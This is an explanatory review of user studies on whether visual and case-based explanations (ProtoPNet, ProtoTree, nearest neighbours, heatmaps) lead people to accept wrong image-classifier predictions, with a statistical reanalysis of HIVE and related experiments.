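# Confirmation bias in users' judgements of image classifier predictions shown with visual explanations

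## What are people shown, and what are they asked?

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, such as bird species or household objects. Some of its predictions are wrong, and the person relying on it often cannot tell which. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build methods that explain each prediction visually. Some of these methods, called case-based explanations, show similar images, or parts of images, from the classifier's training data. In several experiments since 2021, people who saw these explanations often judged wrong predictions to be correct. Some researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, roughly the habit of interpreting evidence as support for what one already believes.

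In one trial from these experiments, a paid online participant sees a photograph of a bird. A model has predicted the bird's species, but the participant isn't told which species it predicted. The participant also sees up to ten pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture marks a region of the photograph, such as the head or a wing, and the other is a patch from an earlier photograph that the model matched with that region. The participant rates how alike the two pictures in each pair look, then answers the main question of whether the prediction is right. The four possible answers run from "confident prediction is incorrect" to "confident prediction is correct", with a "somewhat confident" version of each in between.

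Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) designed this trial in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), a set of tests for comparing explanation methods on human users. Each participant judged ten photographs in random order; the model had classified five correctly and five incorrectly. The number of pairs was "up to ten" because the team removed 331 of the model's 2,000 stored patches before the experiment, which left an average of about eight per species (*Supplementary material for "HIVE"*).

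### Predictions and explanations

A classifier computes a score for each category it can predict. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the category with the largest number becomes the prediction. Many systems also report that number as a confidence score. A user who sees only "lorikeet, 62%" can't tell what in the photograph led to that answer. An explanation offers possible evidence, which the user can in principle check by eye.

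Some explanations are built into the model, which reaches its prediction by comparing the photograph with stored examples and then displays those comparisons. Others are "post hoc", meaning that a separate procedure looks for something to show alongside a finished prediction. What it finds may have played no part in the decision.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of models that compare image parts with stored patches, gives the usual reasons for calling these models, whose explanations are built in, interpretable: the final step is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the stored patches, and the patches reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can confirm the weighted sum by reading the architecture, but whether the patches mean anything to the person looking at them has to be tested with people.

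### How three kinds of case-based explanation work

The bird trial uses ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network, which Chen, Li and colleagues presented in *This Looks Like That* (preprint 2018, published 2019). Its first stage is an ordinary convolutional network, the standard type of neural network for images at the time. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a few hundred numbers that encode the content of one region.

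A prototype is a list of the same length, and the model learns ten for each species. During training, it replaces each prototype with the closest cell from a training photograph of the same species. Each prototype therefore corresponds to a patch of a photograph, and the user sees that patch.

To classify a new photograph, the model takes a prototype and measures its distance *d* to each of the 49 cells. It keeps the closest cell and converts the distance into a similarity score:

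$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small positive constant ε keeps the fraction finite when the match is perfect. At a large distance, the fraction is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. The score climbs steeply as the distance shrinks. If ε were 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 would score 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 would score 4.6, and a perfect match would score 9.2. The scale has no everyday meaning, so a viewer could not guess from a score of 4 whether the match is good.

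Each species then receives a weighted sum of the scores. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a species and its own prototypes and −0.5 between that species and the prototypes of other species. A last round of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so each species' total comes almost entirely from its own prototypes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototypical woodpecker head and 4.392 against a prototypical wing. With weights of 1, those two matches would add 10.891 to the species' total. The model adds the weighted scores from the other prototypes, calculates every other species' total in the same way, and uses a softmax to turn the totals into probabilities.

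A complete explanation would therefore cover 200 species and 2,000 matches. Kim and colleagues judged that unrealistic for a human reader and showed only the prototypes of the predicted species, in shuffled order, without scores or weights. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that a display split by class, with the scores hidden, departs from how the model reaches its decision. They also point out that ProtoPNet marks each match with a rectangle, which can cover far more of the bird than the region that produced the score. Both points are fair, although any usable display would have to leave out most of the 2,000 matches. They limit what the trial can establish about ProtoPNet's full reasoning, but they matter less if the question is what people conclude from a page of similar-looking patches.

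**ProtoTree**, introduced in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020; conference version 2021), arranges prototypes in a decision tree to reduce the number of matches. Each node, or branching point, holds one prototype. The model finds the region of the photograph closest to that prototype, at distance *d*, and computes exp(−*d*), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. If the result is above 0.5 (a distance below about 0.69), the model treats the prototype as present and sends the photograph right; otherwise it treats the prototype as absent and sends the photograph left. The path ends at a leaf, which gives the species.

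During training, the photograph goes down both branches, with a weight of exp(−*d*) on the right and the remainder on the left. Following only a single path after training barely reduces accuracy, from 82.20% to 82.07% on a set of 200 bird species. That path has about eight steps on average, while the whole tree contains roughly 200 prototypes. In one example from Nauta and colleagues, the tree identifies a Scarlet Tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

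In that last step, the viewer has to check that something is absent, which means being satisfied that nothing anywhere in the photograph resembles the patch. Checking that something is present involves comparing two patches.

**Nearest neighbours.** The simplest case-based explanation shows whole training images. A trained network represents each image as a long list of numbers, and researchers call the space of all such lists its feature space. Images that the network represents similarly lie close together in this space. The nearest neighbour of a new photograph is the training image closest to it there.

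Two studies from overlapping teams used this idea in different ways. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) retrieved the neighbours after ResNet-34, a widely used convolutional network, had predicted a label. They picked the three training images *from the predicted class* whose features were closest to those of the input image, measured by straight-line distance. If the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, the user sees the three lorikeets that most resemble this bee-eater.

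Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, used a classifier that bases its predictions on similar training images. It represents each image as a list of numbers, using features from ResNet-50, and ranks all training images by their cosine distance from the input, which depends only on the angle between the two lists. The twenty closest images each vote for their own class, and the most common class wins. The confidence score is the winner's share of the vote. The user then sees up to five of the images that voted for the winner. If a class wins with two votes out of twenty, the user sees a confidence of 10% and two images, but not the eighteen neighbours from other classes.

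The built-in version is faithful to the vote in that every picture it shows counted towards the prediction, but it selects those pictures from only one side of the vote.

The usual comparison for all of these is the heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the image regions said to have mattered for a prediction. GradCAM, the most common heatmap method in these experiments, is applied after the network has made its prediction. It estimates which regions raised the predicted class's score by using gradients, which measure how strongly that score responds to small changes in the last convolutional layer. BagNet has its heatmaps built in, since it adds up evidence from small regions of the image and predicts the class with the largest total. A heatmap shows the viewer where to look but not what the region is supposed to resemble, and Chen and colleagues proposed prototypes to supply that information.

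### Three ways of asking

Experimenters have put these explanations to people in three main formats.

| Task | What people see | What they answer | What counts as right | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | One prediction with its explanation | How confident they are that it is correct or incorrect | Leaning "correct" on a correct prediction, "incorrect" on a wrong one | 50% |
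| Distinction | Explanations for several candidate classes of one image | Which class is correct | The class the image really belongs to | 25% with four candidates |
| Accept/reject | One prediction, usually with the class name | Yes or no | Yes to a correct prediction, no to a wrong one | 50% |

The bird trial is an agreement task. Like an accept/reject task, it shows a person a single prediction and asks them to judge it, but participants have different information to go on. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants would have to use the explanation. In the 2021 accept/reject study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants saw the name, the confidence score, a short dictionary definition of the class and three sample images of it, with or without an explanation. Someone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can reject a wrong "lorikeet" from memory without looking at the neighbours.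 Showing the name therefore makes it harder to tell what any one answer depended on, but it also allows for a control group that judges predictions from the name and the confidence score alone.

In the distinction task, Kim and colleagues showed four explanations side by side, so participants had to choose between them rather than just say yes. For a correctly classified photograph, the explanations were for the model's four highest-scoring classes. For a misclassified photograph, they were for the top three classes and the true class, so that the correct answer was always among the options. The team used misclassified photographs only with the two heatmap methods.

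Only the agreement and accept/reject tasks yield a wrong-acceptance rate, the share of incorrect predictions that people judge to be correct. In both tasks, the experimenter also chooses the base rate, the share of predictions that are correct. The base rate was 50% in the bird trial, but the same ProtoPNet is right on 79.9% of the standard test photographs, according to the supplementary material for HIVE. Participants therefore saw errors about two and a half times as often as an ordinary user of that model would.

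### Why birds, and why people who do not know them

Most of the photographs come from two collections. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species, about half for training and half for testing. ImageNet is more general, with about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, roughly half of them man-made objects. It includes 120 breeds of dog, which researchers sometimes test separately because most people find them as hard to identify as birds.

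The participants are nearly always lay people. For agreement tasks, this is partly deliberate, because an ornithologist could name the bird and ignore the explanation, while a layperson usually has to rely on the explanation or guess. ImageNet has the opposite problem, since almost everyone can tell a toaster from a hen. Kim and colleagues considered the task too easy to reveal anything about explanations when participants could see the class names.

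Lay people can still do what the trial asks of them. In choosing their own datasets, Davoodi and colleagues note that participants need to know what a bird is, but not how to tell one species from another. Judging whether two wings look alike takes no training, but knowing whether that likeness identifies the species takes some, because closely related birds share most of their markings. Davoodi and colleagues therefore fault HIVE for scoring answers against the true species when nothing suggested that participants could tell 200 species apart. Kim and colleagues concede that an ideal evaluation would use bird experts or the users of a real system.

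### Why the answers matter

According to the project page for Princeton Visual AI Lab's *HIVE*, the first requirement for an explanation that assists human decisions is that it let users distinguish correct from incorrect predictions. This is a stricter standard than being clear or well liked. An explanation meant to expose errors is useful only if it leads people to reject more wrong predictions without also rejecting correct ones. A participant who answers "incorrect" to all ten bird photographs catches every error without learning anything from the patches.

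People can also do worse with an explanation than without one. In the 2022 accept/reject study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants judging bird species with no explanation rejected 41% of the wrong predictions, while those who saw nearest neighbours rejected 33%. About sixty people took part in each condition. However, the two groups judged different classifiers on different samples of photographs, so the nearest neighbours may not explain all, or even most, of the eight-point gap.

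## How often do people judge wrong predictions to be correct?

On average, people in HIVE's agreement study judged about 60% of the wrong predictions they saw to be correct, a pattern Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. The average covers six groups of 50 people, each shown one kind of explanation. The rate varied a good deal between groups. Among people judging birds, it was 67% for those who saw GradCAM heatmaps and 54% for those who saw ProtoPNet's prototypes, which is close enough to half that guessing could have produced it.

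### How Kim and colleagues ran the study

The study appeared as a preprint in December 2021 and at ECCV, a computer vision conference, in 2022. Kim and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All participants lived in the United States, had completed over 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 98%. On average, they rated their machine learning experience between having heard about it and knowing the basics.

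Participants first read a plain-language description of the explanation method and saw two sample explanations for comparison, one for a correct prediction and one for an incorrect one. They then judged the same ten photographs as in the bird trial, half of them misclassified, on the same four-point scale, with the class names hidden. Choosing either of the two "correct" answers counts as accepting the prediction, however hesitant the person was.

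The team prepared ten sets of photographs for each method and gave each set to five people. Each wrong-acceptance rate is therefore based on 250 judgements of at most 50 different wrong predictions.

All the models were convolutional networks with similar accuracy on birds. The ResNet-50 judged by the GradCAM group classifies 81.0% of the test photographs correctly, BagNet 74.2% and ProtoTree 81.7%. But each group judged the mistakes of a different model. If one model's mistakes are easier to spot than another's, that alone would produce a difference between groups.

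Kim and colleagues also changed what the models normally display. Besides hiding ProtoPNet's scores and weights, they removed its activation maps, which mark how strongly each region matched. They wanted participants to rate the similarity of each pair themselves, and they shuffled the pairs because the original order, from most to least similar, might have swayed the ratings. For ProtoTree, they removed the similarity scores and made the decision path vertical instead of horizontal, so that people could scroll from the first decision to the last. They rescaled each heatmap separately, which gives a map with weak evidence much the same range of colours as one with strong evidence.

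As a result, none of the groups could tell from the display how strong the evidence was. The pictures for a prediction that only narrowly beat the alternatives could be as vivid as those for a near-certain one. The original displays might have given people some warning of weak evidence, so the acceptance rates apply only to displays of the pictures alone.

### The acceptance rates

The table gives the share of correct and wrong predictions that people accepted, with the mean rating in brackets. Ratings run from 1 (confident that the prediction is incorrect) to 4 (confident that it is correct), so the midpoint is 2.5. The last two columns are calculated from the published means and standard deviations, and Kim and colleagues do not report them in this form.

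| Photographs | Explanation | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | 95% interval for wrong accepted | *t* against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | GradCAM | 72.4% (2.9) | 67.2% (2.8) | 60–74% | 5.0 |
| Birds (CUB) | BagNet | 75.6% (3.0) | 57.6% (2.7) | 49–66% | 1.9 |
| Birds (CUB) | ProtoPNet | 73.2% (3.0) | 53.6% (2.4) | 43–64% | 0.7 |
| Birds (CUB) | ProtoTree | 66.0% (2.8) | 62.8% (2.7) | 53–73% | 2.6 |
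| ImageNet | GradCAM | 70.8% (2.9) | 55.2% (2.7) | 46–64% | 1.2 |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 66.0% (2.8) | 64.4% (2.7) | 57–72% | 3.8 |

The *t* value is the distance from 50% divided by the standard error, which is the standard deviation between participants divided by the square root of the number of participants (50). For GradCAM on birds, the distance is 17.2 points and the standard error is 24.3/7.07, or 3.4 points, so *t* is 5.0. With 50 participants, a value above about 2.0 is significant at the 5% level. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of test and italicized the results in their table that did not differ significantly from 50%.

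By this calculation, three of the six rates are reliably above half: GradCAM and ProtoTree on birds, and BagNet on ImageNet. BagNet on birds falls just short. ProtoPNet falls well short, with an interval that runs from a modest tendency to reject wrong predictions to a strong tendency to accept them. Kim and colleagues' project page, which describes an earlier version of the study, gives a stricter threshold of 0.1%. At that threshold, the ProtoTree rate would not be reliably above half either.

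On average across the six groups, people judged 60.1% of wrong predictions to be correct, with an interval of roughly 57% to 64%. The average for the two prototype methods alone is 58.2%, and its interval (about 51% to 65%) stays above half only because of ProtoTree. The results therefore support the general finding that people shown these explanations accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, but they do not establish it for ProtoPNet, the best-known case-based method of the four.

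These intervals are probably a little too narrow. The *t*-test treats the 50 people in a group as independent, but five people judged each set of photographs, so anything unusual about a set affected all five. This matters little for GradCAM's 67.2%, which is far from the threshold, but it could matter for ProtoTree.

### A closer look at the prototype groups

Kim and colleagues write that participants in all the studies tended to believe both correct and incorrect predictions. For ProtoPNet, whether they did so depends on the measure. Participants accepted the incorrect predictions in slightly more than half of their answers, but the mean rating was 2.4, just below the midpoint.

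The 53.6% acceptance rate and the mean of 2.4 are consistent because people who rejected a prediction were more confident than people who accepted one. If everyone had chosen one of the two "somewhat confident" answers, with the same acceptance rate, the mean would have been 2.54. For the mean to be 2.4, people must have chosen "confident prediction is incorrect" more often than "confident prediction is correct", by about 14 answers in every 100 (between 9 and 19, allowing for rounding).

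Davoodi and colleagues distrust graded ratings of this kind because people may not agree on what each option means. One person's "somewhat confident" may be another's "confident". This is a reason to give little weight to a difference of a tenth of a point on the scale. The problem affects the acceptance rates less, because they depend only on which side of the scale a person chose.

People in the ProtoPNet group also varied a surprising amount in how many wrong predictions they accepted, with a standard deviation of 35.9 percentage points. Each person judged only five wrong predictions, so chance would produce some spread, but if everyone had been equally likely to accept each one, the standard deviation would have been about 22 points. If equal numbers of people had accepted none, one, two, three, four and all five, it would have been 34.2 points.

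So either some people accepted nearly every wrong prediction while others rejected nearly every one, or some sets of photographs were far more convincing than others. The published figures don't show which, but in either case 54% does not describe a typical participant.

ProtoTree shows a similar spread (34.4 points), and here there is a clue to its source. Kim and colleagues give the overall score for this group as 53.6%, with a standard deviation of 15.2 points. If people's accuracy on correct predictions had been unrelated to their accuracy on wrong ones, the standard deviation of the overall score would have been about 24 points. The smaller figure suggests that the people who accepted most of the correct predictions also tended to accept most of the wrong ones, as they would if they differed mainly in how readily they said yes. (People accepted 66.0% of the correct predictions and rejected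 37.2% of the wrong ones, which gives an overall score of 51.6%, not 53.6%, so one of the published numbers may be slightly off. The inference does not depend on which.)

ProtoTree may also have done poorly because people did not understand decision trees. Kim and colleagues checked this in two ways. They asked participants questions about a simple tree for classifying fruit, and 86.5% of the answers were correct. They also ran a second version of the agreement study, in which 50 people picked out the first step they disagreed with instead of rating every prototype. The overall score was 52.8%, and neither version differed reliably from guessing.

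People in the ProtoPNet group had to rate every pair of patches before judging the prediction, and they took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as people who saw heatmaps. Rating the patches might have helped them catch errors, which could partly explain why they accepted fewer wrong predictions. With ProtoTree, dropping the ratings made almost no difference to the overall score, but nobody ran the equivalent check for ProtoPNet.

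### What happened when people also saw example images

Heatmaps, unlike prototypes, don't include training photographs. To make the comparison fairer, Kim and colleagues repeated each heatmap study with new groups of 50 people, who also saw three example images of the predicted class. The *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* gives the results.

| Photographs | Explanation | Correct accepted, without → with examples | Wrong accepted, without → with examples |
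|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | GradCAM | 72.4% → 83.2% | 67.2% → 63.2% |
| Birds (CUB) | BagNet | 75.6% → 83.6% | 57.6% → 55.6% |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 70.8% → 78.4% | 55.2% → 56.4% |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 66.0% → 77.2% | 64.4% → 57.2% |

Acceptance of correct predictions rose in every row, by 9.4 points on average. Acceptance of wrong predictions fell by 3.0 points on average, which could be due to chance. None of the four changes for wrong predictions was individually significant.

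Only the first column rose, whereas both should have risen if pictures of the predicted class simply made people more agreeable. Most likely, the examples helped people recognise a good match but did little to help them recognise a bad one. Kim and colleagues stress that people with examples still accepted between 55.6% and 63.2% of the wrong predictions. Of the four rates in that range, though, only GradCAM's on birds is reliably above half.

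This variant is the closest HIVE comes to testing what case-based material adds, and its results give no sign that the material makes people more likely to accept wrong predictions. The bird results for the different formats give no sign of this either. On average, participants judged wrong predictions to be correct 62.4% of the time with the two heatmap methods alone, 59.4% with heatmaps and example images, and 58.2% with the two prototype methods. These averages cannot rank the formats because the models and their mistakes differ, but they make it hard to argue that people are especially vulnerable to case-based explanations.

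### How well people thought they understood

Kim and colleagues asked participants three times to rate their own understanding of the method, on a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". Across their 19 studies, including those that used the distinction task, the average rating was 3.7 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task. It dropped to 3.5 after participants were told how well they had done. Several people wrote that they had expected a better score, and nobody wrote that they had expected a worse one.

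The drop came mostly from the agreement studies. After people saw their scores, their average rating of their own understanding fell by about 0.4 in the eleven agreement studies and by 0.1 in the eight distinction studies. The largest fall, from 3.9 to 3.0, was in the group that judged GradCAM heatmaps on ImageNet. People in the ProtoPNet group judged about 60% of the predictions correctly. They rated their understanding at 4.0 before they saw their scores and 3.7 afterwards.

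People couldn't tell how badly they were doing at the task, because they received no feedback and accepting a wrong prediction felt the same as accepting a correct one. If a designer had asked them whether the explanations were clear, they would have said yes, but the designer would have learned little about how many wrong predictions they had accepted.

Participants still valued explanations after learning their own disappointing scores. At the end of each study, they said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. On average, they asked for 6.2 percentage points more accuracy in a low-risk setting, such as identifying birds for educational purposes, and 10.9 points more in a high-risk one, such as autonomous driving.

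### Later studies with newer prototype methods

In two later studies, people answered the same kind of question about newer prototype methods. Both studies are independent of Kim and colleagues, but they come from overlapping teams centred on Jagiellonian University in Kraków, so they are not independent of each other.

The newer methods attach prototypes to a pretrained network. Each channel in the last layer of such a network responds to a mixture of visual features. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) leaves the rest of the network unchanged and trains a new final stage, in which each channel should respond to a single feature, such as a white stalk on a mushroom. For each of the channels that mattered most to a prediction, it shows the five training images that activate that channel most strongly. Users therefore see rows of matching patches, whereas ProtoPNet shows one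 patch at a time.

*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) builds similar displays without altering the network's predictions. It multiplies the channels by a matrix that separates the features, then cancels the multiplication before the network computes its class scores.

Each team recruited 60 people per dataset through Clickworker, another crowdsourcing platform, and each person judged 20 predictions. The table compares their results with those for HIVE's two prototype methods.

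| Photographs | Method | Year | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | ProtoPNet | 2021 | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds (CUB) | ProtoTree | 2021 | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Birds (CUB) | InfoDisent | 2024 | 80.7% | 57.3% |
| Birds (CUB) | EPIC | 2025 | 61.1% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet | InfoDisent | 2024 | 60.2% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet | EPIC | 2025 | 63.7% | 55.3% |

For birds, all four rates of accepting wrong predictions are above half. EPIC's is the highest, and people who saw its explanations accepted wrong predictions more often than correct ones. Borycki and colleagues describe this as difficulty in identifying incorrect predictions, in line with earlier work. That description is too weak, because on their figures for EPIC, a participant's answer of "correct" was, if anything, a mild sign that the prediction was wrong. The result is more striking because the team had excluded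 anyone who gave the same answer to all 20 questions, which removed people who said "correct" every time without thinking.

Borycki and colleagues do not say how many of the 20 predictions were wrong. The standard deviations they report match those of single yes-or-no answers, so these figures don't show how much participants differed. The 70.6% rate for birds still seems reliably above 50%, because it would be about 3.5 standard errors above that level even if each of the 60 participants had judged only one wrong prediction. The 55.3% rate for ImageNet may or may not be statistically significant, depending on how many of the predictions were wrong.

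InfoDisent's result for ImageNet is the only one below 50% in either table. Struski and colleagues conclude that their participants were less overconfident than if they had guessed at random. This fits the ImageNet result but not the one for birds, where people accepted 57.3% of the wrong predictions. The standard deviation reported for ImageNet, 9.9 points, is also puzzlingly small. If each person had judged ten wrong predictions, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 16 points. The reported value probably measures something other than differences between participants, so a *t*-test like the one for HIVE would mean little here.

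Neither team retested ProtoPNet or GradCAM. Both printed HIVE's numbers next to their own, although the participants, platform, number of questions and models had all changed. A difference of a few points between rows of the table is therefore no evidence that one method is better than another. The two studies do add a second platform, new models and new participants, and their basic result on birds was the same as HIVE's.

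More recent studies of prototypes have mostly not asked people whether a prediction was right. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) instead had people rate how similar computer-generated prototypes looked to a photograph and choose between competing explanations. *DisParQ* (2026) borrows from HIVE, but instead had its 120 participants find the region of a new image that matched a prototype. *Tell me why* (2025) introduces another prototype model, and its user study covers only whether each prototype stands for a consistent concept. Its authors note that they did not examine what happens when the explanation serves to justify a prediction, and that testing its use in a clinic would need a protocol like HIVE.

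## Do the explanations cause the belief, or would people accept the prediction anyway?

Explanations probably make people accept some wrong predictions that they would otherwise have rejected, but HIVE's 60% does not measure that effect. Experiments with a control group suggest a much smaller effect. Showing similar images raised people's ratings of wrong predictions by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale for handwritten digits. For dog breeds, it raised the share of wrong predictions that people accepted by about nine percentage points. It made no clear difference for everyday objects.

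### The comparison missing from HIVE

Kim and colleagues compared their participants with chance (50%) rather than with people who saw no explanations. They explain in a footnote that a no-explanation control group would have had no relevant information, because they hid the class names. Participants in that group would have seen a photograph of a bird and had to say whether a model had identified it correctly, without knowing the model's answer.

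A group shown no explanations would have struggled to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. But its answers would have shown how often people say "correct" when they have almost nothing to go on, and there is no reason to expect that to be half the time. Suppose people assume that the model is right 80% of the time, which is roughly true of the bird models in HIVE. To get the best score, they should answer "correct" for every photograph, and so accept all of the wrong predictions. If they instead said "correct" only as often as they expected it to be true, they would accept 80% of the wrong predictions. Compared with either of these, a participant who accepts 60% has become more suspicious after seeing the explanations.

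The explanations could just as well be causing the belief. People might suspect that such a test contains many errors and lean towards answering "incorrect". If they would have accepted 40% of the wrong predictions without explanations, then accepting 60% with them is a large increase. HIVE's results are consistent with both possibilities, so its abstract's statement that explanations "engender human trust, even for incorrect predictions" is stronger than the study design supports.

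Even the gap between correct and wrong predictions is hard to interpret without a control. On average, HIVE's participants accepted 71% of the correct predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. The explanations may have caused this difference, but even with the names hidden, the photographs alone could have caused it too. Classifiers tend to fail on odd photographs, such as a bird half hidden by leaves, and participants could have seen without an explanation that a photograph was odd.

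A better design was already in use outside computer vision. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared decisions that people made without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanation, which separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Predictions tended to improve people's accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further.

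Measuring only users' accuracy can miss a change in belief. If half the predictions are wrong and explanations raise acceptance of both correct and wrong predictions by ten percentage points, users' accuracy stays the same. To find out whether explanations make people accept wrong predictions, researchers need a control group that sees no explanations and separate results for the wrong predictions.

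### Handwritten digits

A group at University College Dublin ran several controlled experiments using a convolutional network that classified images from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten numerals. To explain the network's answers, the researchers extracted weights that indicate which features of an image mattered to it, then used those weights in a separate nearest-neighbour search of the training data. They call the network and the search together a twin system. If the network misclassifies a sloppy 9 as a 4, the user sees the 9, the label "4" and the three training images that the search ranks closest.

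This task is much easier than judging birds. Participants can see the label and have read numerals since childhood, so they can check every answer without the explanation.

*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) reports that people who saw the neighbours rated the network's errors as more correct than people who saw no explanation did, but they still recognised them as errors. The neighbours did not change how people rated correct classifications. Kenny and colleagues published the first results of this work in 2020 and 2021.

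*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments with 349 people in total. One group saw the three nearest neighbours, while the control group saw three unrelated digits.

| Experiment | Participants | Rating of errors with neighbours | Rating of errors with unrelated digits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 165 | 1.82 | 1.62 | 0.20 |
| Second | 184 | 1.40 | 1.24 | 0.16 |

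The ratings run from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more correct. All four averages are near the bottom of the scale, so participants can have accepted only a minority of the errors. If everyone who rejected an error rated it 1 and everyone who accepted one rated it 4, an average of 1.82 would mean that people accepted 27% of the errors. Any other pattern of ratings with the same average would mean they accepted fewer. The same calculation gives a limit of 13% for the second experiment.

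A difference of 0.20 could mean that one rating in five moved from 1 to 2, in which case nobody changed their mind about whether the network was right. It could also mean that one rating in twenty moved from 1 to 5. Both would change the average by the same amount, but the first seems more likely because the digits are so easy to read. Someone who sees that other people's 4s look much like this 9 may find the mistake more forgivable and give it a 2, while still believing that the digit is a 9.

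An advantage of this control is that both groups looked at three extra images. But the unrelated digits might have lowered ratings, rather than the neighbours raising them. The ratings of correct classifications help a little here. They were presumably close to the top of the scale, with plenty of room to fall, yet people who saw unrelated digits didn't rate them lower. So the neighbours probably did raise the ratings of errors. But we can't conclude much about neighbours from the lack of any effect on correct classifications, since those ratings had hardly any room to rise.

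Seeing neighbours as explanations made individual mistakes look slightly better to people but did not change their overall trust in the classifier. Ford, Kenny and Keane also varied how many of the classifications were wrong. Once the error rate rose above 4%, people trusted the system less and judged it less correct and less reasonable as a whole.

Oddly, people who saw more errors thought worse of the classifier but rated each error as *more* correct. One possible reason is that a mistake stands out more when it is rare. Another is that people who see many errors start to distinguish bad ones from very bad ones, and so use more of the scale. The images may also matter, because an experimenter who needs more errors may have to include less blatant ones. These reasons have nothing to do with the explanations, but a test in which half the predictions are wrong may itself make each error look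 more acceptable than it would to an ordinary user, who sees errors only occasionally.

### Dogs and everyday objects

The 2021 accept/reject study by Nguyen and colleagues is the most informative controlled experiment on photographs. It tested 320 lay people, 161 on ImageNet and 159 on dog breeds. The control group saw no explanation, while the other groups saw either three nearest neighbours or one of three heatmaps. For each dataset, 30 to 35 people saw each kind of display.

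Each person answered 40 questions, including ten easy checks. Nguyen and colleagues kept only people who passed all ten checks on ImageNet, or at least eight on dogs, so careless clicking should matter less here than in many online studies. They drew the photographs for the other 30 questions from three equal pools: correctly classified photographs, ordinary misclassified ones, and "adversarial" ones, which the team had altered slightly to make the network fail. The table covers only the ordinary photographs.

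| Display | ImageNet: correct accepted | ImageNet: wrong accepted | Dogs: correct accepted | Dogs: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Salient-object heatmap | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |

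The control group, which saw no explanations, accepted 58% of the wrong dog labels, almost the same as HIVE's 60%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two studies used different tasks and participants in the dog study could see the label and the confidence score. The control group's result still shows that a rate of about 60% can occur without explanations.

Nearest neighbours raised the rate for dogs by 8.7 points, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. It compares about 350 judgements with about 310, so its standard error would be roughly 3.7 points if every judgement were independent, making the difference 2.3 standard errors. But each person made about ten judgements, and some people accept more readily than others, so the true uncertainty is larger and the effect is borderline on this figure alone.

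The adversarial photographs strengthen the case. When Nguyen and colleagues included them, overall accuracy on dogs was significantly lower with neighbours (57.2%) than without explanations (61.7%). People shown neighbours accepted more of the correct labels, which should have improved their accuracy, so the whole loss must come from accepting more of the wrong ones. Acceptance of adversarial errors, calculated from the published averages, rose from about 32% to about 42%, much the same increase as for ordinary errors.

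The neighbours increased acceptance of ordinary errors at every level of model confidence. Acceptance rose from 33% to 44% when the model's confidence was below 30%, from 67% to 75% when it was between 40% and 60%, and from 74% to 81% when it was at least 80%. In the control group, acceptance of errors was 41 points higher at the highest confidence level than at the lowest, a much larger difference than the neighbours made. The displayed confidence may not explain all of that difference, because confident errors may also be harder to spot by eye.

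On ImageNet, showing the neighbours did not make users' judgements worse. Acceptance of ordinary errors fell by 2.5 points, which is well within chance, and rejection of adversarial errors rose by about four points. Most people can see that a bee-eater lacks a lorikeet's colours, but they can't tell a mountain dog from a breed that looks nearly the same.

Heatmaps can have similar effects, so the problem isn't specific to case-based explanations. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the parts of the image that best support the predicted class, raised acceptance of wrong dog labels by as much as the neighbours did. The salient-object heatmap comes from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object and takes no account of the classifier, which makes it something like a placebo. People who saw it accepted fewer dog labels than the control group, whether the labels were wrong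 or correct, so adding a picture doesn't automatically make people agree. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the extra rejections to the poor quality of these heatmaps, which would mean that people were reacting to what the pictures showed.

The control group also saw the three sample images of the predicted class, so the experiment measures the effect of adding the nearest neighbours to three typical examples. It doesn't show how the nearest neighbours would affect someone who had seen no pictures of the breed. They might matter more to that person, or might help.

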